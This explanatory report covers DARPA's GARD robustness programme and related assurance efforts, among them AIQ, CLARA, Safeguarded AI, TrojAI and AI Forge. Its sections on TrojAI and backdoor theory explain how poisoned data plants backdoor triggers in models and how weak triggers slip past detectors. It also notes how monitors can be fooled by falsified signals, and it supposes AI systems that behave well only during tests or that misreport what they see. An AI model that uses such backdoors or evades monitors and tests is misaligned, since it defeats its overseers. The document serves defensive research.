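Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a four-year research programme in which DARPA set numerical targets for defences against evasion and poisoning attacks. It produced public tools for testing AI systems and funded a range of theoretical work. DARPA does not appear to have published final scores, so it is not known whether the defences met their targets.

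### The 2019 plan

In February 2019, DARPA announced three objectives for the programme: to develop a theory of what makes a system defensible, to design defences that work against broad classes of attack, and to test them in realistic scenarios. Several teams would work on theory and defences, and one would build the testbed. An organisation chosen for theory or defences could not also join the testing team, so that no organisation would evaluate its own work.

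Hava Siegelmann launched the programme, and Bruce Draper took over shortly before work began. Draper said in a 2023 podcast interview, the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, that GARD had about 15 partners. Universities had developed most of the defences, while IBM, MITRE and Two Six Technologies did much of the work on testing. Intel (2020) announced that it would lead one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology.

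The plan covered 48 months in three phases. In the first 12 months, the defended systems would have a single sensor, such as one camera. In the next 18 months, they would have several sensors of the same kind. In the last 18, they would combine different kinds, such as video and sound, and their defences would adapt to the attack. Every defence team had to work on still images and at least one of sound and video.

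The plan covered white-box and black-box attackers. DARPA also included physical attacks, such as stickers on street signs, because they get past any defence that protects only images already inside the system. At least one test in each phase had to take place in the physical world.

DARPA excluded random noise from GARD because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that noise would almost never produce. It also excluded privacy, data theft, ordinary cybersecurity and attacks on real military systems. It did not accept methods that only detect an attack, although a detector could form part of a defence.

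### Two measures of a defence

DARPA's two main measures use four accuracies, all for the same task:

- N is the accuracy of an undefended system that nobody attacks.
- P is its accuracy under attack.
- B is the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, called the baseline. DARPA gave the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues as an example.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

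The defence figure of merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P).

The defence improvement over baseline defence (DIBD) compares the accuracy that the new defence restores with the accuracy that the baseline restores:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P).

Suppose an attack lowers a system's accuracy from 90% to 10%. The baseline defence raises it to 35%, and the new defence raises it to 50%. The new defence restores 40 of the 80 lost points, so its DFOM is 0.5. The baseline restores 25 points, so the DIBD is 40/25, or 1.6.

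The table gives the targets that a defence had to exceed in each phase, with the DFOM first and the DIBD second.

| Input | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.95 and 3 |
| Sound | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |
| Video | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |

The defence in the example would pass the first phase and fail the second.

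Because scores vary with the inputs tested, DARPA wanted the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the values from random samples. It presumably meant that nine in ten samples should reach the target, although the phrase literally means that only the best tenth need to do so.

Neither formula includes the new defence's accuracy on unaltered inputs. A defence with 50% accuracy under attack gets the same two scores whether it classifies 89% or 55% of unaltered inputs correctly. This omission matters because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. DARPA planned to consider other measures, including computing time and energy use, but set no numerical targets for them.

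### Some targets were out of reach

The DIBD is the new defence's DFOM divided by the baseline's. A defence that restores all the lost accuracy has a DFOM of 1, so the highest possible DIBD is 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM. A DIBD of 3 is possible only if the baseline restores no more than a third of the lost accuracy, and a DIBD of 100 only if it restores no more than 1%. In the example above, a perfect defence would have a DIBD of 3.2.

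The CIFAR-10 results on RobustBench show how demanding this is. For ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, N is 94.78%, P is 0% and the 2017 form of adversarial training gives a B of 44.04%. The leading network's accuracy of 73.71% under attack gives a DFOM of 0.78 and a DIBD of 1.67. This result, the best in the field seven years after the announcement, would therefore miss the second-phase DIBD target. A DIBD of 3 would need an accuracy of 132%. A DFOM of 0.95 would need about 90%, which is where Bartoldson and colleagues expect accuracy under attack to level off.

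GARD's own test scenarios were different but had the same problem. Armory's *Scenarios*, the documentation for the programme's testbed, gives baseline results up to January 2022. In one scenario, a network sorts aerial photographs into 45 kinds of scene. Adding the same faint pattern to every photograph lowers its accuracy from 93% to 6%, and JPEG compression brings it back to 40%. A perfect defence, which would restore the original 93%, would have a DIBD of 2.56, and a DIBD of 3 would require an accuracy of 108%.

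The measure fails if the baseline has no effect or lowers accuracy. When the attack on the aerial photographs uses a visible patch instead, accuracy falls to 23% without a defence and 21% with compression. A new defence that restored it to 60% would get a DIBD of −18.5. For a network that combines radar and optical satellite images, accuracy under attack is zero with or without the baseline, so the formula divides by zero.

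Video had the highest target. Armory lists 15 attack settings for a system that recognises human actions. In five of them, the DIBD is undefined or negative for any improvement. In the other ten, a defence that restored all the lost accuracy would score between about 1.1 and 92, below the final target of 100.

These calculations use the baselines in the documentation, which were mostly forms of file compression. DARPA may have used other baselines or revised its targets, which it had set before the evaluators designed the scenarios. A target of 100 for sound and video makes sense only if DARPA expected existing defences to be almost useless there. That was a reasonable guess for sound, because according to the announcement nobody had yet published a physical attack on audio systems or a defence against one. But a very weak baseline makes the score unstable. If P is 0% and B is 1%, raising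 B to 2% halves the DIBD.

### A guarantee in the title, published attacks in the tests

In *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the DARPA statement that launched GARD, Siegelmann said that machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived." Neither measure can show that it is, because M covers only empirical robustness.

DARPA also limited the attacks to published ones. The testing team could adapt these to a scenario and add new ones as they appeared, but the research teams could not develop novel attacks to advance their own work. This restriction is serious because Tramèr and colleagues found that breaking a new defence often takes a new attack.

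The testers partly made up for it by calling for stronger attacks in Armory's first scenarios, from June 2020. These included attacks designed against the particular defence and attackers with full knowledge of the model, which the 2019 plan had scheduled for the last phase. Testing against such attacks makes M a better estimate of robust accuracy.

The theory teams had the task closest to the programme's title. DARPA asked them for defences with performance bounds that depended on the threat and on the defender's resources. It set no numerical target for what they should prove and planned to judge them mainly by their papers. In the second phase, for example, at least two papers had to contain generally useful results.

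DARPA measured accuracy under attack and did not set a target for certified robust accuracy, although Cohen and colleagues published certified results for ImageNet in the same year. A certified target would have been much narrower than the programme. Cohen and colleagues' method, randomised smoothing, covers changes of limited ℓ2 length, whereas GARD's attackers could use stickers, altered speech and poisoned training data. Measuring accuracy let DARPA test defences against attacks that nobody yet knew how to certify a defence against, but it meant that success would not amount to a guarantee.

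Draper's expectations were more modest than the programme's title suggests. He told the Open Source Initiative that he did not think any one defence would be perfect forever, and hoped that a community of developers would answer each new attack with a new defence. He also said that practice was ahead of theory, and wished for a measure like key length in encryption. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so users can judge from the length roughly how much work an attack takes. The certified radius is the nearest equivalent for a classifier, but it measures how far an attacker must change an input, not how hard it is to find a change that works.

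### What the test scenarios showed

In Armory's baseline results, a second sensor did not protect a network that combines radar and optical images. The network assigns places to 17 climate zones with 58.3% accuracy. An attacker who controls a patch covering 5% of either image reduces this to zero, even without being able to alter the other image.

In simulated driving scenes, adding a depth sensor made a detector of vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights much less vulnerable to a small patch. With only a colour camera, the patch lowered the detector's score from 0.43 to 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the depth sensor, which the attacker could not alter, the score fell only from 0.51 to 0.48. These figures are rough because they come from ten images. The contrast suggests that extra sensors help only if the network uses the intact one when they disagree, which ordinary training does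 not ensure.

Simple defences mostly did badly. One attack on a speech recogniser raised the share of wrong words from 10% to 46%, and compressing the recording as an MP3 raised it further, to 53%. The strongest attack on an object detector made it report a chosen object 99% of the time, with or without JPEG compression. The main exception was compression used against an attack that changes selected frames of a video. It raised accuracy from zero to 81% when the changes were very small, but only to 23% when they were about four times as large.

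In one poisoning scenario, the attacker plants a backdoor in training images of German traffic signs, and the defender tries to filter out the poisoned images. The testers checked whether the clean images the filter removed came from only a few classes, which accuracy would not show. A filter might mistake unusual signs for poisoned ones and leave the model worse at recognising them.

### The public tools

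DARPA released the programme's main tools in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). One of them, Armory, runs a chosen attack against a chosen defence in a fixed scenario, so that different teams can repeat the same test. It takes most of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences for developers. GARD improved ART, which IBM started in 2018, before DARPA announced the programme, according to VentureBeat's *When is ART useful*. ART's website lists 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules.

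APRICOT is a set of over 1,000 photographs of scenes containing printed patches, each designed to make an object detector report something that is not there. Because the patches are fixed, a tester cannot redesign them against a new defence. A second set, Dynamic APRICOT, has blank green boards in place of the patches, photographed from several distances, heights and angles. The tester can design a patch against the new defence on a computer and insert it into the picture with the lighting of the original scene, without having to print and photograph it.

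Google Research contributed a collection of defences known to be broken. Each represents a common approach to defence, and researchers practise testing defences by working out why it fails. This training addresses the weak testing that Athalye et al. and Tramèr et al. had exposed.

Draper compared this openness to cryptography, where designers publish their methods so that others can attack them. The tools were also meant for civilians. Draper worried, for example, about an attack that makes self-driving cars crash all over a city.

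### The theory that GARD paid for

Some of the funded theoretical work concerns how far current classifiers are from the best possible one. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the pairing method of Bhagoji and colleagues from two classes to any number.

With three classes, the limit on a classifier's accuracy no longer depends only on which pairs of pictures the attacker can make identical. Suppose pictures of a plane, a bird and a ship lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the attacker can move each picture by up to ε. If the sides are 1.9ε long, the attacker can make any two pictures identical, but not all three. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input can protect only one of the pictures, because when two are made identical, it must get at least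 one of them wrong. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible classes gets each picture right half the time. If the sides shrink to 1.7ε, the attacker can make all three pictures identical, and no classifier can be right more than a third of the time on average. With only two classes, choosing at random never gives a better result.

For a whole dataset, Dai and colleagues give each image a probability q that the classifier gets it right under attack. If the attacker can make a group of images from different classes identical, their q values can add up to at most 1. The best possible classifier has the highest average q within these limits. Finding that average is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, but it can be very slow to solve when there are many groups.

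They compared this optimum with networks trained to tell planes, birds and ships apart, using 1,000 images of each. When attacks were of a size for which the lowest possible error was close to zero, adversarial training did not get the error much below 60%, compared with 67% for random guessing. Larger networks helped slightly against weak attacks but not against strong ones. The best certified network for all ten CIFAR-10 classes had an error of 60% for ℓ2 changes of up to 1, where the optimum was zero.

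As in the two-class work, the optimum applies only to the images in the collection. The comparison with adversarial training is still informative, because the networks were trained on these same images and failed to fit them robustly, although a classifier can do so.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studied what makes a backdoor possible. Both researchers had also worked on the 2020 result about the limits of randomised smoothing. The paper acknowledges a DARPA agreement without naming GARD, but the agreement's number comes directly before that of a known GARD award.

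Their explanation is that a model can have room to learn something extra without changing its answers on ordinary data. Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first lies between −1 and 1 and its sign is the correct label, while the second is always zero in real data. An attacker takes some negative examples, sets the second coordinate to 2 as a trigger, labels them positive and adds them to the training set. A linear classifier that uses the sign of the two coordinates' sum fits all the training data. It is also right on every ordinary input, so measuring its accuracy on clean data would not reveal that it labels every input with the trigger positive.

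Manoj and Blum defined the memorisation capacity of a learning problem as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a model can assign arbitrary labels while still being right on real data. They proved that, in their framework, a backdoor attack is possible if and only if this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker. For linear classifiers with d input coordinates, the capacity is at least d − s if the data vary in only s independent directions. If d is large enough compared with s, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to know what the data look like. The capacity is zero for some linear classifiers whose data fill the whole input space.

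The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the VC dimension and the desired success rate, but not on the number of clean examples. The poisoned share of the training set can therefore be arbitrarily small. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in language models four years later. The theorem shows why adding clean data need not weaken an attack, but it does not directly explain their result because it is about classifiers that fit all their training data.

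This result is in some tension with the law of robustness, because the extra parameters that the law requires may also give an attacker more room for a backdoor. The defender's best option is to find the poisoned examples before training. Manoj and Blum proved that, under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is about as hard as filtering out the poisoned examples. They also showed that adversarial training can reveal a backdoor, because a model cannot robustly fit a training set with enough poisoned examples. For this to work, the defender must know which kinds of trigger are possible. The finding is compatible with the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker controls the training and supplies a finished model.

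Other funded papers covered a range of subjects. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) studies guarantees for models that describe each input with a few learned features. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning and backdoors, notes that researchers lacked controlled comparisons of attacks and defences. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021), which addresses performance on the examples a model handles worst, was funded under an agreement titled "Provably Robust Deep Learning".

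### After the funding ended

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said DARPA had given some of the programme's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Turek called the defences state of the art, but the article gives no scores, and DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, lists the tools without evaluation results.

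The testing tools have outlasted the programme. IBM had moved ART to a Linux Foundation body in 2020, so its hosting did not depend on DARPA. Some of its methods now form HEART, a library for people who test models for the Defense Department and part of the AI office's wider set of test tools. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* reports that DARPA planned a related programme for the military systems that GARD had left out.

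## How do other government programmes define assurance?

Assurance means documented grounds for trusting that a system will behave as required. In GARD, those grounds were mainly a system's accuracy under attack. Two newer DARPA programmes, AIQ and CLARA, seek mathematical guarantees about AI in ordinary use. Even if they succeed, they would not show that a system resists an attacker. The US programmes that assume an attacker mostly rely on tests.

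### Predicting how well a model will perform

DARPA started Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) in 2024 because it considered that existing tests of generative AI predicted later performance poorly. The programme's web page, *AIQ*, compares these tests to quizzes written for people. Rewording a question can change the answer, so DARPA wants guarantees about questions that nobody has asked yet.

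DARPA's call for proposals *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) states the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee a quantified account of what an AI system can do. It also attributes some of the apparent unpredictability of AI systems to poor scoring. Suppose a task requires ten correct words in a row, and three models of increasing size have a 50%, 70% and 90% chance of getting each word right. Their chances of getting all ten right are 0.1%, 3% and 35%. A test that scores only complete answers would make the ability seem to appear suddenly, although the underlying skill improved steadily.

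AIQ has three levels of difficulty. For specific problems, researchers use a model's results on some questions to predict its results on others, and the prediction should be within 5% of the measured value. For classes of problems, they predict performance across a whole kind of task. For natural classes, they start from the task and predict which model design suits it, for example whether Llama or Microsoft's Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning. The first 18-month phase covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations of classes and the choice of design.

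Some teams develop the theory and others test it, and no organisation may do both. DARPA suggests several mathematical tools, including limits on a model's Lipschitz constant. The testing teams must use Llama and at least one other model, such as an image generator, to show that a result holds for more than one system.

How hard the 5% target is to meet depends on where the new questions come from. If they come from the same source as the test questions, and a model's true score is 90%, elementary statistics shows that about 140 randomly chosen test questions are enough to estimate that score to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Meeting the target requires a new theory when the new questions differ from the test questions, as they usually do once people start using a system.

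Kitware, a software company, has a $3.7 million contract to test the theorists' predictions on full-scale models. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes "evaluation cards" that record a claim about a system and the conditions under which it applies, so that developers and testers agree on the claim. The abstract of Shafto's 2026 keynote, which reviewed AIQ's first year, mentions promising directions but gives no measured results.

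AIQ's targets do not involve an attacker. The call for proposals mentions one security problem, that simple prompts can extract thousands of characters of a model's training data, but only as an example of the harm done by a lack of theory. Kitware plans to use adversarial techniques to generate difficult and unfamiliar questions, which makes the test harder but does not establish a worst case. A theory could perfectly predict the undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images without predicting that the network fails completely under attack.

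### Proving each answer

In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, Grosof (2026), who manages the DARPA programme of that name, defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability. The definition applies to individual answers. A system is verifiable if a program can automatically prove that its outputs are correct, and explainable if people who are not logicians can follow the proof.

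Automated reasoning, an older branch of AI, applies written rules to known facts and records every step. Grosof describes a 2015 pilot that checked banking transactions against Regulation W, a US Federal Reserve rule. The program produced a proof for each conclusion, worked about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process it was compared with, and raised about 100 times fewer false alarms. But rules of this kind apply to a narrow range of tasks. They cannot recognise a vehicle in a photograph, for example, which neural networks can do, though with weak assurance.

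Companies often combine learning and reasoning by letting a language model send questions to a separate reasoning program. DARPA officials think such systems typically have weak assurance and lack real safeguards, according to *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026). In its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), DARPA contrasts this arrangement with reasoning in the "guts" of the learned model, where both training and prediction are based on logic.

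Grosof's example of a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus suggests why the separate arrangement is weak. Suppose a language model reads the sensor reports and describes the scene to a reasoning program, which checks whether the rules allow an attack. If the model leaves out the bus, the program can correctly prove that the rules allow an attack in the scene as described. The proof covers only the program's reasoning, so it also doesn't prevent the model from misreporting or ignoring the program's answer.

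Grosof points to DeepProbLog, an existing system that trains a neural network and a set of probabilistic rules together. In a standard demonstration, the system receives pictures of two handwritten digits and their sum, but no labels for the individual digits. The rule for addition is part of the model. If the sum is 8, nine pairs are possible, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0. The rules add up the probabilities that the network gives to these pairs, and training adjusts the network to raise the total. The network therefore learns to read individual digits.

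Reasoning with probabilities can require an infeasible amount of computation. For 600 statements that may each be true or false, a complete table of joint probabilities has 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 tables of 1,024 entries each are enough, or 61,440 entries in total. In real problems the groups are not given in advance, and DARPA expects finding such structure to be one of the programme's technical challenges.

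CLARA's targets require the time to compute an answer to grow at most polynomially with the size of the input, and in the second phase the same limit applies to training time. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method meets such a target for every network. Grosof proposes letting the reasoning program label statements "undefined" when settling them would take too long, much as an incomplete verifier returns "unknown".

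The other targets include full verifiability, an error rate no higher than that of the best existing system, and greater reliability, including in unusual cases. Even a fully verified system can make errors, because a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises. If a network mistakes a school bus for a lorry, the system can prove that the rules allow an attack. Building the rules into the model may make such mistakes rarer, but it cannot rule them out.

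An attacker could cause this mistake on purpose, for instance with a patch on the bus, but none of CLARA's targets measures accuracy under attack. One prospective applicant asked how guarantees were possible when they depend on the network's probabilities being accurate. DARPA replied that systems should report probabilities along with how far to trust them, for example by giving upper and lower bounds. Such bounds would help against an attacker only if they held for every allowed change to the input, as the certificates in earlier sections do.

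It is too early for results. DARPA (2026) moved the planned start to 22 June 2026, and the two phases last 24 months in total. Each team can receive at most $2 million. Teams may use language models as components, but DARPA will not supply them.

### Limiting the harm from a learned component

Another approach is to prove something about the rest of the system, since nobody can prove much about the network itself. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, focused on vehicles with learned components. It combined proofs made during design with monitors that check the vehicle while it runs.

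Suppose an aircraft uses a camera and a neural network to stay in the middle of a runway as it taxis. A monitor compares the network's estimate of the aircraft's position with a second source, such as satellite navigation. If the two differ by more than a set distance, a simple backup controller stops the aircraft. Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor detects a dangerous error in time and that the backup can stop the aircraft before it leaves the runway, and both the monitor and the backup are much simpler than the network.

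This works against any error in the network, including errors caused by an attacker, as long as the monitor's information is accurate. An attacker who can also falsify the satellite signal could defeat the monitor. Even without falsifying that signal, an attacker might be able to stop the aircraft repeatedly by making the two sources disagree, which is harmless on an empty taxiway but dangerous in front of a landing aircraft.

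The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must decide what evidence is needed to approve a learned component for flight. Such a component has no written specification to check it against, so EASA's 2024 guidance describes learning assurance, a planned series of checks on the data, the training and the finished model. The developer first defines the conditions in which the component may operate, such as the types of runway, weather and lighting, then shows that the data cover those conditions and that the model remains accurate and stable within them. Stability here mostly means stability under ordinary disturbances. The guidance deals with deliberate attacks mainly through separate information security requirements.

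Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched with £59 million, has the most ambitious definition of assurance. Under ARIA's original 2024 plan, researchers would build a mathematical model of part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and write an exact specification of what counts as safe. An advanced AI system would then propose a way of running the grid and a proof that the chance of breaking the specification in that model stays below a stated limit, and a simpler program would check the proof.

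Nobody has to trust the AI system in this design, because a false proof would fail the check. This protects against a badly behaved AI better than testing does, since the AI cannot pass by behaving well only during the tests. But the guarantee covers only the mathematical model. If the model assumes that electricity meter readings are accurate, the proof does not apply once an attacker falsifies them. Someone would have to anticipate such attacks and include them in the model.

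### Searching for hidden backdoors

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, addressed deliberate attacks from the start. Its teams built programs that inspect a finished model and estimate the probability that it has a backdoor. The programme began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to removing backdoors. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

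The testers trained many clean and backdoored models and kept some secret. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the testers ran on the secret models, and IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard. This prevented teams from tuning a detector to the exact test models. However, Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still overfitted to one round of the competition and did worse on models from other rounds.

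Two kinds of detector worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, usually after the detector has been trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the attacker's answer on many different inputs. For example, if a tiny patch makes the model classify every traffic sign as a speed limit sign, the model may have a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes much more computation than weight analysis and can fail when the trigger is large or varies between inputs.

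The main score was the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In the final report's results for trigger inversion, the best detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in the first four image-classification rounds, 0.96 on one set of object detectors, 0.71 on models that inspect network traffic, and 1.00 on language models.

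The perfect score on language models is less reassuring than it looks, because that round counted a model as backdoored only if its triggers each worked more than 95% of the time. The testers later ran the best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and at least one of the four detectors that had scored 1.00 did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors typically lowered scores by less than 0.05. But a weaker backdoor may be enough for an attacker. If a trigger works 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 97%.

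The final report calls language models a security crisis. Attackers can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger, and there are far too many possible texts to search. The programme did not cover agents or larger frontier models, such as those with more than seven billion parameters.

Clean models can contain triggers that nobody planted, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass, so a patch of grass can act as a trigger. Natural trojans often led to false alarms. But an attacker could exploit such a weakness just as well as a planted one, so the alarm may still be useful to a buyer who wants to know whether a model is safe to use.

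For the removal of backdoors, the testers used a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of ordinary accuracy kept).

Suppose a trigger works 90% of the time before treatment and 9% afterwards, while accuracy on ordinary inputs falls from 95% to 90%. The treatment removes 90% of the attack's success and keeps about 95% of the accuracy, so the fidelity, which is their product, is about 0.85. For a clean model, fidelity is just the share of accuracy kept, so a treatment that damages healthy models scores lower. GARD's two measures had no such penalty for lost accuracy.

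On one set of image classifiers, removing some of the weights gave a fidelity of 0.52. A method from the research institute SRI reached at least 0.94, and attacks against it succeeded 7% of the time. The method compares the network's internal activity on each input with its activity on 300 reference images and corrects activity that looks abnormal. But it had learned from 288 other sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and a defender facing a new kind of model or trigger may not have such a collection.

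Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee the complete removal of a backdoor, and they list provable guarantees among the goals for future research. Current methods cannot guarantee detection either. A good score shows only that a detector finds backdoors like those the testers planted, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that for some models an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

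### Attacking real vehicles

Most published attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's programme page, *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), says that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risks to military systems remain "largely unknown". RAND similarly found that many attacks meant to hide objects would be hard to carry out in a real operation.

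SABER is a 24-month programme to build a red team, a group that plays the part of the enemy, for battlefield AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a series of exercises on existing ground and air vehicles that the military could deploy soon. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, wants to learn how an enemy could combine several weaknesses to cause real harm, which tests of one model at a time do not reveal.

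Attacking the test vehicles is harder than fooling a single camera. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicle has colour cameras and a laser sensor, and the aircraft has colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors and may use conventional hacking as well as altered objects. The amount of information it receives about the systems varies between tests, which should show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

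These exercises should give a more realistic picture of the danger than any norm-bounded certificate, but they cannot prove that a vehicle is secure. SABER can show that particular attacks work under field conditions, and roughly what they require. Commanders could use these findings to decide which threats are worth defending against, and theorists could use them to choose threat models that match real attacks.

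### What followed the AI Action Plan

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led technology programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The result is AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation developed with the AI standards centre at NIST. University teams will do the research, with access to the models and computing power of leading AI companies.

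The programme's guide for researchers, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), defines adversarial robustness as a system's ability to keep its integrity and intended performance under deliberate attack "from a thinking adversary". It sets five research challenges on the subject:

- Make models resilient to poisoned training data, even when nobody can find the poisoned examples.
- Defend systems against attackers, including AI systems, that probe them repeatedly and adapt.
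- Keep a team of agents working together when an attacker controls some of them.
- Protect models that continue to learn after deployment.
- Create measurements of robustness that officials can rely on when they decide whether to approve a system.

This set of threats is much wider than GARD's and reflects the research on language models described earlier. For example, DARPA now accepts that a small, constant number of poisoned files can be enough to plant a backdoor, and that checking all of a large model's training data is probably impossible. It suggests finding ways to limit how much any suspect part of the data can influence the model. Voting among separately trained models does this, but so far only for small tasks and fine-tuning.

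The guide mixes standards of evidence. For teams of agents, DARPA asks for provably secure protocols and hopes for systems that no attacker can manipulate into a catastrophic failure, an ambition similar to GARD's original one. For attackers that adapt, DARPA aims only to make attacks require more resources. Approval decisions would rest on repeatable tests under stated assumptions. The guide sets no numerical targets for any of the five challenges, so it avoids GARD's impossible scores but gives no way yet to tell whether a project has succeeded.

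Another challenge, under the heading of control, is closer to a guarantee. DARPA wants sandboxes (enclosed environments that limit an agent's actions) that are secure by construction even if the agent cannot be trusted. CaMeL and FIDES already offer a version of this for hostile instructions in documents. AI Forge extends the idea to agents whose own goals may be wrong, and to agents that handle material at several levels of secrecy. Checking every action in advance could make an agent too slow, so DARPA suggests checking only high-stakes actions in advance and the rest afterwards or by sampling. A guarantee that depends on prior approval would then cover only the actions the designers recognised as high-stakes.

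The programme has attracted a lot of interest but has produced little so far. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities for information. In August 2026 GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page of the programme's research forum, listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results.

DARPA has already revised the challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists a second set, which reduces the five robustness challenges to two: keeping a mission going against attackers that adapt, and keeping AI secure and available through compromise and disruption. The new wording places more emphasis on recovery, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. DARPA has also added AI assurance as a separate subject, which covers how to check scientific results that exceed human expertise and how to justify continued trust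 in a system for a particular mission as conditions change.

Under this last definition, a test or proof from last year still provides assurance only if the model, the mission and the likely attackers are unchanged, or if someone has shown that the differences do not matter. None of the earlier programmes is as explicit about this, although Assured Autonomy's monitors served a similar purpose by checking a vehicle throughout its use.

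The table compares the programmes by what they try to assure, what could go wrong, and the evidence they rely on.

| Programme | What it tries to assure | Against what | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIQ | Predictions of a model's performance | New questions in ordinary use | Theorems checked by large-scale tests |
| CLARA | Answers that follow from stated rules | Errors in ordinary use | Automatic proofs and measured error rates |
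| Assured Autonomy | Safe behaviour of a vehicle | Errors in its learned parts | Proofs and monitors during use |
| EASA learning assurance | Fitness of a learned component for flight | Errors within defined operating conditions | Documented checks on data, training and model |
| Safeguarded AI | A low probability of stated harms | Unsafe proposals from an AI system | Proofs about a mathematical model |
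| TrojAI | Absence of backdoors | An attacker who tampers with a model | Detection scores on secret test models |
| SABER | Knowledge of how vehicles fail under attack | An enemy in the field | Red-team exercises |
| AI Forge, robustness challenges | Continued performance under attack | Attackers that adapt | Not yet settled: proofs, defences and standard tests |
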